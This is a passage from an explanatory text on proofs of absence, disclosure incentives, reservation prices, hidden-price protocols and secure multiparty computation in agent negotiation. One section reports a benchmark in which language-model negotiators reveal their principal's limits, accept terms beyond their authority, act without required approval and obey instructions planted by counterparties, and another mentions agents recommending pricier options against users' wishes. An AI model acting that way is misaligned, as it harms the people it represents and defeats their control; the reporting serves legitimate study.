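The registry gives the dealer's agent a proof containing the numbers 19 and 31 and the leaves for 12 and 40. The firm's agent hashes 19 and 31, repeats steps 2 and 3, and checks that it gets the published root. This shows that 19 is the second leaf and 31 is the third. In a sorted list, 25 would have to come between them, so it is absent.

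A tree with a million leaves has about 20 levels, so connecting each of the two neighbours to the root takes about 20 hashes. The whole proof takes about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. The exact number is slightly lower because the two paths meet at the top, as *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (2023) explains.

This proof also reveals two other machines on the list, which their owners might not like. *Non-membership tree*, a research preview, describes how to hide the two neighbouring entries in a list of revoked credentials. The holder proves in zero knowledge that its identifier falls between two adjacent leaves.

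### A registry that cheats

The proof works only if the registry sorted the list. Suppose number 25 is on the list, but a corrupt clerk arranges the leaves as 12, 19, 31, 25. The dealer can still "prove" that its press is absent by showing that 19 and 31 are neighbours, while the lender can prove that the press is present by showing the fourth leaf. Both proofs match the same root. *Accountable Certificate Management using Undeniable Attestations* (2000) notes that tracing this trick would require access to the whole list, which the firm's agent doesn't have.

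Buldas, Laud and Lipmaa (2002), in *Eliminating counterevidence with applications to accountable certificate management*, aimed to make such contradictions practically impossible. They were thinking of court cases, where a judge cannot safely rely on a document if an authority could later produce another that contradicts it. They also objected to treating a missing proof of presence as proof of absence, and wanted the authority to issue an explicit proof either way. Their solution includes a search key in the hash at each branch of the tree, so a verifier following a path can tell whether it leads to the right place.

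A registry can get the same protection by recording the smallest and largest number below each branch. In the clerk's tree, the dealer's agent would then have to reveal that the leaf to the right of 31 holds 25, and the firm's agent would see that the list is out of order.

A registry can also give every possible item its own place. *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees* (Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters, 2016) uses a tree with one leaf for every possible output of a hash function. That is too many leaves to store, but almost all of them are empty, and a computer can calculate the hashes of empty branches as needed. To prove that a press is absent, the registry shows that its leaf is empty. Dahlberg and colleagues could generate a proof in under 4 ms.

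### Accumulators and complete answers

An accumulator represents a whole set by one number and gives proofs that stay the same length however large the set is. Suppose the items are the primes 3, 5 and 7, whose product is 105. The registry publishes *A* = *g*^105 in a group whose size nobody knows. To prove that 11 is absent, the dealer's agent uses the fact that 11 does not divide 105, which lets it find whole numbers such that

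2 · 105 − 19 · 11 = 1

To prove that 11 is not in the set, the registry sends the number 2 and *d* = *g*^19, and the firm's agent checks that *A*^2 = *g* · *d*^11. Both sides equal *g*^210. If 11 were in the set, passing the check would require finding a number whose eleventh power is *g*, and nobody knows a practical way to do that without knowing the size of the group. Real systems first turn each item into a large prime, and a proof takes a few hundred bytes. Whoever set up the group may know its size and could then forge proofs, so the registry should not set it up.

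Sorted lists can also show that a database has returned every match. If the firm's agent asks for all claims on machines numbered 15 to 35, the registry returns 19 and 31 and their outer neighbours, 12 and 40. These four leaves are consecutive, so the registry cannot have skipped a match. A service database sorted by machine and date could answer a request for every repair to this press since 2020 in the same way. Bauer's *Proofs of Zero Knowledge* introduces a related method for checking "no such entry" replies from an untrusted database.

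The registry can still leave a claim off the list before it computes the root, and every later proof will then match the incomplete list.

### Who notices a missing entry?

Cryptocurrency exchanges face this problem when they prove how much they owe. In a proof of liabilities, the exchange commits to a list of customer balances and proves their total. Each customer then checks that the list contains the right balance for their account. An exchange can make its debts look smaller by leaving customers out. The remaining entries still add up to the published total, so only the customers left out can notice.

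If each customer checks with probability *p*, and the exchange omits *k* of them, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026), in *LPOR*, calculate this for an exchange that omits 100 of its ten million customers:

| Share of customers who check | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 99% |

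These checking rates are assumptions. Kim and colleagues assume that at most 0.1% of customers will run the cryptographic scripts that current systems require. They propose a public list that customers can read without special software, and hope it would raise the share who check to between 0.5% and 5%.

In this formula, the chance of detection depends on how many customers are omitted, regardless of how much each is owed. An exchange that wants to hide $10 million of debt could omit 10,000 customers with $1,000 each or one customer with $10 million. If 0.05% of customers check, the chance of detection is about 99% for the small accounts but only 0.05% for the large one.

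Earlier researchers argued that checks by about 0.05% of customers would be enough. Mohamed and Karame (2026), in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities*, reject this because it assumes that customers check independently and at random. An exchange may be able to predict who will check. It could also secretly agree with a customer, Alice, to list her balance as zero in return for letting her withdraw before everyone else. Alice takes little risk, because if she comes to doubt the exchange, she can still run the check and complain as if she were a victim.

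Mohamed and Karame's remedy is to require customers to sign every change to their balance, which auditors can verify without seeing the balances. To appear with a zero balance, Alice would have to sign a withdrawal, and she could no longer claim that the exchange had altered her account without permission. Customers also only have to check the first new proof after they request a change. The exchange could still secretly promise to repay Alice, but she would have only its word for it. The scheme can't reveal a loan from somebody who never had an account.

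### Making hidden entries worthless

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, discourages omission because major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging. Suppose a certificate authority wrongly issues a certificate for a bank's domain name, which would let an impostor pose as the bank, and wants to keep this secret. If the authority logs the certificate, the bank may see it, but without logging, those browsers won't accept it. The bank can't tell whether unlogged certificates exist, but they are much less useful to an impostor.

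The log's operator could also cheat by deleting an entry after the bank has looked, so the operator has to prove that it only ever adds entries. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* presents a design that gives short proofs both of this and of whether an entry is present or absent. According to the paper, existing logs could offer only one of the two, which left the checking to a few trusted auditors. An operator might still show different versions of the log to different people, so Buldas and colleagues would publish each digest where everyone can see it.

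The registry of lenders' claims could work similarly. If the law let a lender take the press from its new owner only when the claim was on the register, the firm would be safe even if the dealer had secretly borrowed against the press. British law applies a related principle to loans secured on a company's assets. A lender that does not register its claim in time can lose its priority if the company fails.

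### What agents would like to rule out

Agents would like to prove several other things about what does not exist, but few of them concern events that anyone has to record.

| Claim | What could support it | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| No lender has a claim on this press | A register on which lenders must list their claims | A claim registered after the proof |
| The firm has no other debts | Records from every lender | Loans from friends, unpaid bills and guarantees |
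| The dealer has no other offer | A log of all offers on a marketplace | Offers by telephone |
| The bidder has no side agreement with the dealer | Usually nothing | Spoken promises |
| There is no second copy of this secret | Hardware that created the secret and never released it | Copies made by breaking into the hardware |

The dealer might want to prove that it has no other offer to persuade the firm to pay for an inspection. A marketplace log could show that nobody else has made an offer there, but it could not cover offers made by telephone. If a sale of the press counted only once it appeared on a public register, the firm could instead ask the dealer to agree to an entry that blocks sales to anyone else for two weeks. This would be easier to enforce, and other offers would matter less.

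Side agreements are more difficult because both parties want them hidden. An honest customer whom an exchange omits has a reason to complain, but a friend who places a sham bid for the dealer does not. The marketplace could pay a large reward to anyone who reveals a written side agreement, which would make the dealer wary of writing one down, but the dealer and a trusted friend could still rely on a spoken promise.

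No register can list all the copies of a secret, because someone can copy a file without leaving a trace. Attestation can provide evidence that a key, such as the guard's, has no second copy, but the evidence has to cover the key's whole life. It is therefore too late to start attesting to a design once an engineer has seen it. Proving that somebody has deleted a file is hard for the same reason, since another copy may remain. Digital coins avoid this problem because the ledger records only one owner for each coin, so copying the data does not create more money, whereas a copied formula works as well as the original.

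### When silence could be innocent

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not future earnings. Unraveling should make managers disclose it, but in Dye's model investors don't know whether the manager has any information. As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the result, investors therefore can't tell whether a silent manager is withholding information or has none.

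In the four-quality example, suppose 20% of sellers at each quality level have no certificate and cannot prove that they lack one. Of 100 sellers, these 20 have to stay silent, and their goods are worth 2.5 on average. The 20 sellers with a certificate for quality 1 also stay silent. This lowers the average for silent sellers to 1.75, which is still more than the 1 they would get by disclosing. Sellers with a certificate for quality 2 or higher still disclose.

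| Share of sellers without a certificate | Qualities that hide their certificate | Price after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None with anything to gain | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.17 |

Honest sellers lose. A seller of quality 4 without a certificate gets 1.75 or 2.17, while a seller of quality 1 profits from the doubt.

Even a small doubt allows a surprising amount of hiding. Suppose quality can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and a share *q* of sellers have no evidence. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, derived an equation for the quality τ below which sellers hide their evidence. *Random Disclosure Costs* restates it, and if disclosure is free it becomes

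*q*(E[*x*] − τ) = (1 − *q*) ∫ *F*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from 0 to τ

Here E[*x*] is the average quality and *F*(*x*) is the share of sellers with quality below *x*. If all qualities are equally likely, the solution is τ = √*q* / (1 + √*q*). When 25% of sellers have no evidence, a third of those with evidence hide it. When only 1% have none, 9% of the rest still hide theirs.

Jung and Kwon also describe how a manager can reveal that it has been withholding information. If investors learn bad news from another source and fear the worst, the manager may release the information to show that things are not so bad. The dealer could make the same mistake if the firm heard a rumour about a cracked frame and the dealer promptly produced an old report calling the crack minor.

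### Bringing back full disclosure

A register of inspections could restart the unraveling. Suppose buyers accept a certificate only if the inspector logged the inspection before starting work. A seller with no certificate can then use a proof of absence to show that nobody has inspected the press. In the notation for evidence structures, these sellers gain a message that sellers with a certificate cannot send. They get 2.5 in the example. A seller that sends neither a certificate nor a proof of absence must be hiding something, so sellers of quality 1 no longer gain from silence.

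This price assumes that sellers don't choose whether a press is inspected. A dealer that suspects a crack in a press would rather not have it inspected, so buyers might sensibly pay less than 2.5 for an uninspected one.

The log also shows repeated attempts. *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) studies agents that can choose how to look for evidence and then show only part of what they find. The other side may or may not see which test the agent took; with college admissions tests, it does. If each inspector has a 20% chance of missing the crack, a dealer that secretly hires three inspectors has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report. With a log of all three inspections, the firm's agent could ask for the other two reports.

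A proof of absence describes the register at only one moment, and the dealer could take out a loan an hour later. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models senders whose information differs only in age. If certification costs anything, senders with fresh information pay for it and those with stale information stay silent. A new Merkle proof takes almost no effort to produce, so the firm's agent should ask for one immediately before payment and be suspicious if the dealer offers last month's.

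Where there is no register, someone with the power to search can make hiding riskier. In Bull and Watson (2018), *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, a person in a court case may or may not have a document, and the court has some chance of discovering it and forcing its disclosure. Suppose an auditor finds 75% of hidden certificates in the example where 20% of sellers have none. If the auditor publishes what it finds and does nothing more, buyers have more reason to believe that a seller who shows no certificate has none, and the price they pay such a seller rises from 1.75 to 2.17. Sellers of quality 2 then try to hide their certificates too. The number of sellers whose certificates stay hidden still falls from 20 to 10 in every 100, but full disclosure does not return.

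Adding a fine of more than 0.5 for each hidden certificate is enough to make everyone disclose. A seller of quality 1 could gain 1.5 by passing for a seller with no certificate, but it would have only a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of paying the fine.

The auditor can find a certificate only if the inspector kept a copy or somebody recorded the payment. If the dealer's own mechanic looked at the frame and wrote nothing down, a search would not reveal it.

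## Can a reservation price be proven?

A later inspection could find a crack in a press's frame even if no one had recorded it. The printing firm's £50,000 limit is harder to check because it is the firm's own judgement of what the press is worth to it. No bank or registry can observe that judgement, so no issuer can vouch for it.

Grossman's definition of a reservation price depends on how satisfied the firm would be with each of the other presses. An outsider can check the firm's income and the prices of those presses, but not the firm's satisfaction. The closest thing to a written record of the firm's limit is usually the number it gave its agent.

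### The number the principal entered

An attestation quote can cover the agent's instructions, but the firm may have entered a false limit. The dealer's trust in that limit should depend on what the firm could gain by lying.

Suppose a good is worth 0.8 to a buyer. The seller's cost is 0.3 or 0.6, equally likely, and the seller's agent reports it truthfully. The agents trade if the reservation price the buyer enters is at least as high as the cost, at a price halfway between the two. A buyer that enters 0.8 pays 0.55 or 0.7 and gains 0.175 on average. If it enters 0.5, it loses the trade when the cost is 0.6, but it pays only 0.4 when the cost is 0.3, and its average gain rises to 0.2.

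| Buyer's entry | Gain if the cost is 0.3 | Gain if the cost is 0.6 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true value) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | No deal | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | No deal | 0.25 |

The best entry is 0.6, which understates the value without losing any deals. If the buyer thinks the low cost is more than about 57% likely, entering 0.3 is better, but a worthwhile trade then fails whenever the cost is 0.6. A quote would correctly confirm either number as the buyer's instruction, though neither is the buyer's value.

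Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general formula for this temptation. The most that a principal can gain by misleading its own agent is

*W* = (payoff from the best action that any instruction could produce) − (payoff from the action that the true instruction produces)

In the example, *W* is 0.275 − 0.175 = 0.1. Honest instructions are best exactly when *W* is zero, and Dube calls the agent loyal in that case. An agent that was told 0.8 and then claimed 0.6 on its own initiative would be loyal, and its principal could safely tell it the truth.

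A dealer can't learn a buyer's true value even by insisting on a loyal agent and an attested instruction. A dealer that sees an entry of 0.8 will ask for nearly 0.8, so the buyer would go back to entering a lower number. A principal can safely tell a loyal agent its true value only while the agent keeps that number secret.

Restrictions on an agent can also make principals exaggerate. Dube had 25 language models from five providers bid in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. The rival bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300, so the best bid was half of what the item was worth to the principal. Without telling the models, Dube reduced the part of each bid above 40 to 40% of its size. Most of the models bid half the stated value, so for an item worth 200 they bid 100, which the rule cut to 64. A principal could restore the bid of 100 by claiming that the item was worth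 380. Exaggerating helped the principal with every model, although Dube imposed the rule and it did not come from any model's safety training. A counterparty that sees the value a principal gave its agent would have to know how the agent uses that value to tell whether it is more likely to be too high or too low.

### Instructions written for the other side to read

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treats bargaining as a matter of tactics, in which each side considers the expectations its actions create. One such tactic, which economists call strategic delegation, is to choose an agent's instructions for their effect on the counterparty. A seller could promise to pay its delegate only if the price reaches a target. If the seller knew the buyer's valuation, it could set the target there and leave the buyer with no gain from the trade. In 1987, the economists Chaim Fershtman and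 Kenneth Judd applied the idea to competing firms, whose owners can sometimes earn more by rewarding managers for sales as well as profit.

Strategic delegation works best when the counterparty can see the instructions and believes the principal will not change them. A human delegate can show a letter from her employer, but she may also carry a second one with different instructions. Attestation makes the instructions easier to believe, so it may give principals more reason to enter false limits.

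### Offers and accounts as bounds

Evidence from outside the firm can at least narrow the range. If a rival buyer will pay the dealer £44,000, the dealer has no reason to accept less from the printing firm on the same terms. A binding rival offer therefore sets a minimum for the dealer's reservation price, as long as the offer is genuine and still open. The reservation price may be higher, for example if the dealer could earn more by renting the press out.

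The same logic puts a ceiling on a buyer's reservation price. If another dealer will sell an identical press for £47,000, the firm has no reason to pay more than that here. Bank balances could not provide this "at most" evidence. The firm doesn't need to prove that it has shown every offer, because a cheaper hidden offer would only lower its limit further.

In the example, though, the other dealer is selling an older press for £43,000. The firm would pay up to that price plus whatever the newer press's advantages are worth to it. This firm values them at £7,000, so its limit is £50,000. Another firm might value them at £3,000 and stop at £46,000, even though both firms could show the same offer. Rival offers put tight bounds on a reservation price only when the goods are nearly interchangeable, such as copper or an hour of standard computing time.

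Audited costs work best as evidence for goods that a seller makes to order. If a manufacturer would have to spend £38,000 on parts and labour to build a new press, it loses money on the sale at any lower price. The £41,000 that the dealer spent is weaker evidence, because the dealer can't get it back by refusing to sell. If the market collapsed and the best rival bid was £30,000, the dealer would rather accept £31,000 than keep the press. Even costs that a seller can avoid by not selling don't set a strict minimum price, since a manufacturer may accept a loss on a first order to win a customer.

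Accounts are better evidence of what a purchase is worth to a firm than to a consumer. A firm wants a press mainly for the profit it will bring, and some of that profit shows up in contracts and ledgers, whereas a consumer's accounts don't show how much they will enjoy a sofa. But a firm's records often help the seller, by showing that the firm would pay more. Suppose the printing firm has a contract that it can fulfil only with this press, and that will bring in £52,000 after other costs. The firm will hide this contract because it is good evidence of a high valuation. To prove a low valuation, the firm would have to show that it has no such contracts, which does require a proof of completeness.

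### Programs with a written objective

A reservation price is easier to prove if it belongs to the program itself. For example, an autonomous program might own its funds and buy computing time to run jobs. Its code assigns a payoff to each job, and it accepts any price below that payoff. If the code gives a job a payoff of $80, the program's reservation price is $80, because there is no principal whose real valuation might differ. The program could prove the figure with a reproducible build and an attestation quote. It could also hide the figure in a commitment and use a range proof to show that the figure is at most $90.

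The payoffs must be impossible to change later, and the rest of the code must act on them. If somebody owns the program and collects its profits, the original problem returns, because the owner could have written $60 into the code for a job worth $80 to them.

Language models are far from this case because they have no line of code that lists their payoffs, and there seems to be no reliable way to read a reservation price from their weights. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) studies personal AI agents that recommend more expensive options to richer users, even when a user has asked them not to. It treats the agents' outputs as all that researchers can measure, and does not assume that the agents have intentions or a utility function. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar "specification-execution gap" in bargaining, where a principal may have promised fair dealing but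 the agent's behaviour depends on how it interprets that promise during the negotiation.

### Do language models keep to their limits?

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests how faithfully language models represent a principal. In each scenario, the model negotiates for a simulated principal over something like a refund, a hospital bill or a second-hand sale. The principal tells the model the worst terms it may accept and which offers it may accept without asking. The model also knows private facts that it should not reveal.

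There are 252 situations, each with seven versions of the counterparty, making 1,764 scenarios. Some counterparties make very low offers or invent deadlines, and others plant instructions for the model in their messages. The counterparty's concessions follow fixed rules, so every model faces the same conditions. If the model reveals its principal's limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and makes no further concessions. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through. In 10% of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists, and the model should walk away.

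A faithful success requires the model to reach the right outcome, stay within its authority, and reveal neither the limit nor other confidential information. Liu tested 17 models with publicly downloadable weights on 1,435 of the scenarios. A simple rule-based agent succeeded in 92% of those scenarios.

| Result | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|
| Faithful success | 6–75% |
| Revealed the principal's limit | 2–80% |
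| Agreed to terms worse than the limit | 1–26% |
| Made a deal or shared a document without the required approval | 2–23% |
| Followed a planted instruction, when there was one | 5–57% |

Across all the models, 48% of the 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach of duty. When the principal tightened the limit during the negotiation, 15% of the later agreements were worse than the new limit. A limit in a prompt is therefore only a rough guide to what the agent will accept, so even an attested prompt would not assure the dealer that the firm's agent will stop at £46,000.

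Most of the models revealed their limits more often than they broke them. In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The model with the best overall score, acting for the customer, asked for $165 but added that she would complain to the authorities unless she got at least $145. The provider gave her $145. An agent that reveals its limit gives its principal another reason to enter a false one. If the customer had told the agent that her limit was $155, the same mistake might have earned her $10 more.

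These results may make today's agents look worse than they are. Liu notes that, unlike the scripted counterparty, real language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. The test also left out the leading commercial models and any model with more than 120 billion parameters, and it limited or switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

Liu tried remedies on only one model. Instructions about the agent's duties did not significantly raise faithful success there. Ordinary code that checked binding actions prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it could not stop the model from revealing secrets in its messages.

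### Binding the agent to a price

The firm can use the same kind of code by putting its limit in the guard that holds the agent's signing key. If the guard refuses to sign any purchase above £46,000, a quote can prove this to the dealer. The dealer still doesn't know what the press is worth to the firm, but it knows this agent cannot accept £50,000, which is often all it needs to know when deciding what price to ask.

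A binding limit would save the sale that the dealer lost by asking for £50,000 when the firm's true limit was £46,000. However, a firm with a true limit of £50,000 can also set its guard to £46,000. A firm of any type can send the message "our agent cannot pay more than £46,000", so the message is not hard evidence of the firm's type. The binding limit is a strategic commitment, and the firm will choose the number that suits it best.

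If the firm knows that the dealer would accept £44,000, it can set the limit just above that. In the original example, the dealer earned £3,000 on average by asking for £50,000, and half of the sales failed. With the limit, every sale goes through, but the firm takes nearly all of the average gain of £4,000.

A firm that does not know the dealer's reservation price has to guess. Suppose it would pay up to £50,000 and thinks the dealer's reservation price is equally likely to be anywhere from £40,000 to £50,000. If it can bind itself to a single offer, its best choice is £45,000, which the dealer will refuse half the time.

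The dealer can bind its agent too. If the firm's guard blocks any price above £46,000 and the dealer's guard blocks any price below £49,000, the two agents cannot trade, even when both principals would gain from a sale. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models bargainers who can commit to their demands because they lose something by backing down. Bargainers who know each other well agree at once, but the model also has equilibria with delay.

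The guard binds the agent but not the firm, which could issue a new mandate for £49,000 the next day. To bind itself, the firm has to make backing down expensive, for example by leaving a deposit with a third party who keeps the money if the firm buys this press for more than £46,000. A firm that values the press at £50,000 could gain at most £4,000 by exceeding that limit, so a £4,000 deposit would remove the incentive. With a deposit of only £2,000, it would still pay up to £48,000. The firm might also avoid the penalty by buying through another company it owns.

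### Goethe's sealed note

A dealer that publishes a binding price may reveal its reservation price. In the example of the mandate ceiling, the dealer's best fixed price was £48,000, halfway between its reservation price of £44,000 and the firm's highest possible limit of £52,000. As Canetti and colleagues point out, a buyer that knows what the seller believes can work backwards from the published price to the reservation price, here £44,000. If the firm's limit is £46,000, it will refuse to pay £48,000, but it can offer £44,500 next week.

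In 1797, Johann Wolfgang von Goethe bound himself to a price that the buyer could not see. *Goethe's Second-Price Auction* (Moldovanu and Tietzel, 1998) describes how he offered his epic poem *Hermann and Dorothea* to the publisher Vieweg. Goethe gave a sealed note with his price to an intermediary, Counsel Böttiger. If Vieweg bid less than this price, Goethe would take the note back unopened and end the negotiation. If Vieweg bid more, he would pay only the price in the note.

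Vieweg's bid decided whether he got the poem but not what he paid, so his best bid was the most he was willing to pay. The same rule would remove the reason for false instructions in the earlier example. If the buyer with a value of 0.8 faced a sealed price equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, it would gain 0.35 on average by entering 0.8, but only 0.25 by entering 0.5.

Moldovanu and Tietzel think Goethe mainly wanted to learn what his work was worth. German publishers kept their sales figures secret, partly because there was no effective copyright and a successful book attracted pirate editions. A take-it-or-leave-it price would have earned Goethe just as much, but it would have told him only whether Vieweg's valuation was above or below that price.

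The plan failed because Böttiger revealed the price. He wrote to Vieweg that the bid could not be less than 200 Friedrichs d'or, which was worth exactly the 1,000 talers in the note. Vieweg bid that amount. Goethe got his price but did not learn how much more Vieweg would have paid. Tietzel estimates that Vieweg made a profit of about 2,600 talers on the first edition.

Liu's results suggest that a language model given its principal's price could easily make the same kind of disclosure. A sealed price is therefore safer in a small separate program than in the model's prompt.

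### A hidden price without an intermediary

Goethe needed Böttiger because a secret price is hard to enforce. Without a third party to hold the note, the seller could wait for the bid and then claim that the note had named a higher price. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Canetti and colleagues replace the intermediary with a protocol that works for a hidden price or for more complicated rules:

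1. **Commitment.** The seller sends a cryptographic commitment to its rules. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rules reward honest reports and that no honest buyer will lose by taking part.
2. **Report.** The buyer checks the proof, decides whether to take part and reports its valuation.
3. **Outcome.** The seller announces the result and proves in zero knowledge that it follows from the hidden rules and the buyer's report.

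Any fixed price has the properties in step 1, so a seller with a single price can skip that proof. Suppose the dealer's price is a multiple of £1,000 from £40,000 to £55,000. The dealer writes £48,000 as 8, the number of thousands above £40,000. In binary this is 1000, and the dealer seals each digit separately. For a 0 it sends *g*^*r*, and for a 1 it sends *h*^*r*, with a new random *r* each time. The dealer does not know how *g* and *h* are related, so it cannot later open a 0 as a 1.

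The firm then reports a limit of £46,000, or 6. The dealer has to prove that its hidden number is at least 7, which is 0111 in binary. A four-digit binary number is at least 0111 if its first digit is 1 or its other three digits are all 1. The dealer therefore proves three statements:

- The first or the second digit is 1.
- The first or the third digit is 1.
- The first or the fourth digit is 1.

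For each statement, the dealer shows that it knows the exponent of *h* behind one of the two sealed digits, using the same either-or method as the range proof. The firm learns only that the price is at least £47,000. If the firm had reported £48,000 or more, the dealer would have opened all four digits and sold the press for £48,000. Canetti and colleagues say that the calculations are light enough to run on a smartwatch.

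If two presses are for sale, the price of the unsold one can stay hidden permanently, because the dealer proves only that the firm would not have been better off buying it. A lottery can hide the price of an item even after it is sold. If the hidden price is $48, the buyer might pay $64 with a probability of 75% and otherwise nothing, which averages $48. The buyer would see only what it paid. An agent that makes many small purchases might accept the risk.

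The protocol gives two main guarantees, both assuming that nobody has enough computing power to break the cryptography. Under the hiding guarantee, if two sets of rules would give the same outcome for the buyer's report, the buyer can do almost no better than guess which one the seller used. Under the committing guarantee, if all the checks pass, the outcome almost certainly follows from valid rules that the seller fixed before seeing the report.

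If the dealer breaks its commitment, it fails a check, so the firm finds out. But the protocol cannot punish the dealer or make it hand over the press. Enforcement requires a court, a deposit or a guard that can sign only the correct outcome.

The firm also learns little about the dealer's reservation price from the hidden price, because the dealer chose £48,000 to make a profit and would have accepted £44,000. But the firm has revealed its real limit of £46,000, so after the failed sale the dealer could offer the press at that price outside the protocol, and the firm would gain nothing by accepting.

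A firm that expects such an offer has a reason to report a lower limit. Moldovanu and Tietzel note that the prospect of future deals gave Vieweg a similar reason to bid less than his true valuation, although another deal was unlikely because Goethe kept changing publishers. The dealer still has a press to sell, so to get an honest report, it would also have to bind itself not to make the firm another offer.

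## Computing a deal without revealing the inputs

The hidden-price protocol of Canetti and colleagues keeps the dealer's price secret, but the firm still has to report its limit to the dealer. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) can hide both numbers. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2009) describes the goal as matching what a trusted party would do if it received every input privately, computed the result and announced only that result.

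### Adding numbers that nobody shows

Suppose three printing firms own the same model of press and want to know the average yearly repair cost, but none will reveal its figure. The costs are 20, 35 and 14, in hundreds of pounds. Each firm splits its number into three random pieces whose sum has that number as its last two digits. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other firms.

| Owner and cost | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
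|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 | 71 | 88 | 61 |
| B: 35 | 12 | 90 | 33 |
| C: 14 | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Last two digits of the total | 33 | 85 | 51 |

Each firm adds the pieces it holds and announces the total. The three totals add up to 169, which leaves 69, so the average is 23. B has seen only one random piece of A's cost, 88, and can learn nothing from it about the actual cost, 20. But if B and C work together, they can find A's cost by subtracting their own costs from 69. MPC doesn't hide what participants can work out from the result and their own inputs.

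This method, additive secret sharing, computes sums with very little computation. It is less useful for a bargain between two agents. They could secret-share the firm's limit of £50,000 and the dealer's limit of £44,000 and subtract, but revealing the difference, £6,000, would let each side work out the other's limit. They need to learn only whether the difference is positive, and comparisons take much more computation than additions.

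### A circuit that compares two limits

A garbled circuit is a common way for two parties to make such a comparison. In the simplest case, each limit is a single binary digit. They should make a deal only if the firm's digit is 1 and the dealer's is 0.

The dealer's agent picks two random labels for each digit, one meaning 0 and one meaning 1, and two more for the answer. For each of the four combinations of digits, it then encrypts the correct answer label so that decrypting it requires one label from each side.

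| Firm's digit | Dealer's digit | Labels needed to open | Label inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 417 and 358 | 640 (no deal) |
| 0 | 1 | 417 and 771 | 640 (no deal) |
| 1 | 0 | 902 and 358 | 125 (deal) |
| 1 | 1 | 902 and 771 | 640 (no deal) |

The dealer's agent shuffles the four encrypted labels and sends them to the firm's agent, along with the label for the dealer's digit, say 358. The firm's agent can't tell whether 358 means 0 or 1. It also needs the label for its own digit, 1, but asking for that label, 902, would reveal the digit to the dealer's agent, and receiving both 417 and 902 would let the firm's agent decrypt two of the four labels.

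Oblivious transfer solves this problem. The firm's agent sends two public keys whose product must equal a fixed number. Because of this rule, the firm's agent can know the private key for only one of them, and the dealer's agent can't tell which. The dealer's agent encrypts 417 with the first key and 902 with the second, and the firm's agent can read only the one it needs, 902. It uses 902 and 358 to decrypt a single label, 125, and the dealer's agent confirms that this label means "deal".

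Longer numbers take one such step per binary digit, from the lowest to the highest. Each step keeps the earlier answer unless the two digits differ, in which case the new comparison replaces it. During these steps, the firm's agent sees only meaningless labels. Sixteen digits cover every whole number of pounds up to 65,535. Another few dozen steps can work out a price and release it only if there is a deal. A standard optimisation brings each step to 32 bytes, so the circuit takes up less than 2 KB, not counting the oblivious transfers.

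Two-party comparisons are fast enough for negotiation. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) reports that checking whether a buyer's and a seller's price ranges overlap takes 120 ms on a high-end device. It compares the numbers under an encryption scheme that allows addition, rather than with a garbled circuit. A garbled circuit for the same check should take no longer, excluding network delay.

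In this simple form, the protocol relies on the dealer's agent to build the agreed circuit, but a dishonest agent could build one that outputs the firm's limit. To prevent this, the firm's agent can demand many copies, open a random selection to check them, and use the rest. This multiplies the work, but the circuit is small.

### What the price gives away

If the price is set halfway between the two limits, each side can work out the other's limit after a deal. A firm that entered £50,000 and sees a price of £47,000 can calculate that the dealer entered £44,000. If the circuit instead picked a random price between the two limits, a firm that saw £47,000 would learn only that the dealer had entered £47,000 or less.

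When there is no deal, the dealer learns only that the firm's number was below its own. But if the dealer can repeat the comparison, it can enter a different false number each time and narrow down the firm's limit, as it could with repeated requests for proof of authority. The agents should therefore agree to run the comparison only once for each press.

### The Danish sugar-beet auction

The first large practical use of MPC was to set a price for Danish farmers. Several thousand of them grew sugar beets under contract for Danisco, the country's only beet processor. When the EU cut its support for beet production, the contracts needed to move to the farms where growing beets was still most profitable.

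The farmers and Danisco chose a double auction, in which each bidder states how much it would buy or sell at every possible price, and everyone trades at the price where supply meets demand. If Danisco had seen the bids, it would have learned how productive each farm was while it was renegotiating the farmers' contracts. Danisco would not let the growers' association run the auction alone, because some contracts secured farmers' debts to Danisco. Hiring an outside consultancy would have been expensive.

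Danisco, the association and the research team therefore each ran one of three servers, and the bidders' computers split every number among them using a form of secret sharing. To share a quantity such as 7, a computer picked a random line that equals 7 at *x* = 0, such as 7 + 3*x*, and sent the servers its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two servers could combine their values to recover the line and read the bids, but one server's values alone revealed nothing about them.

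The servers added up demand and supply at each of 4,000 prices without seeing any bid. They then compared the two totals at the middle price, moved to the half of the prices that had to contain the final price, and repeated this, so about 12 secure comparisons were enough. The comparison results revealed nothing beyond the final price, because anyone who knows that price can infer them.

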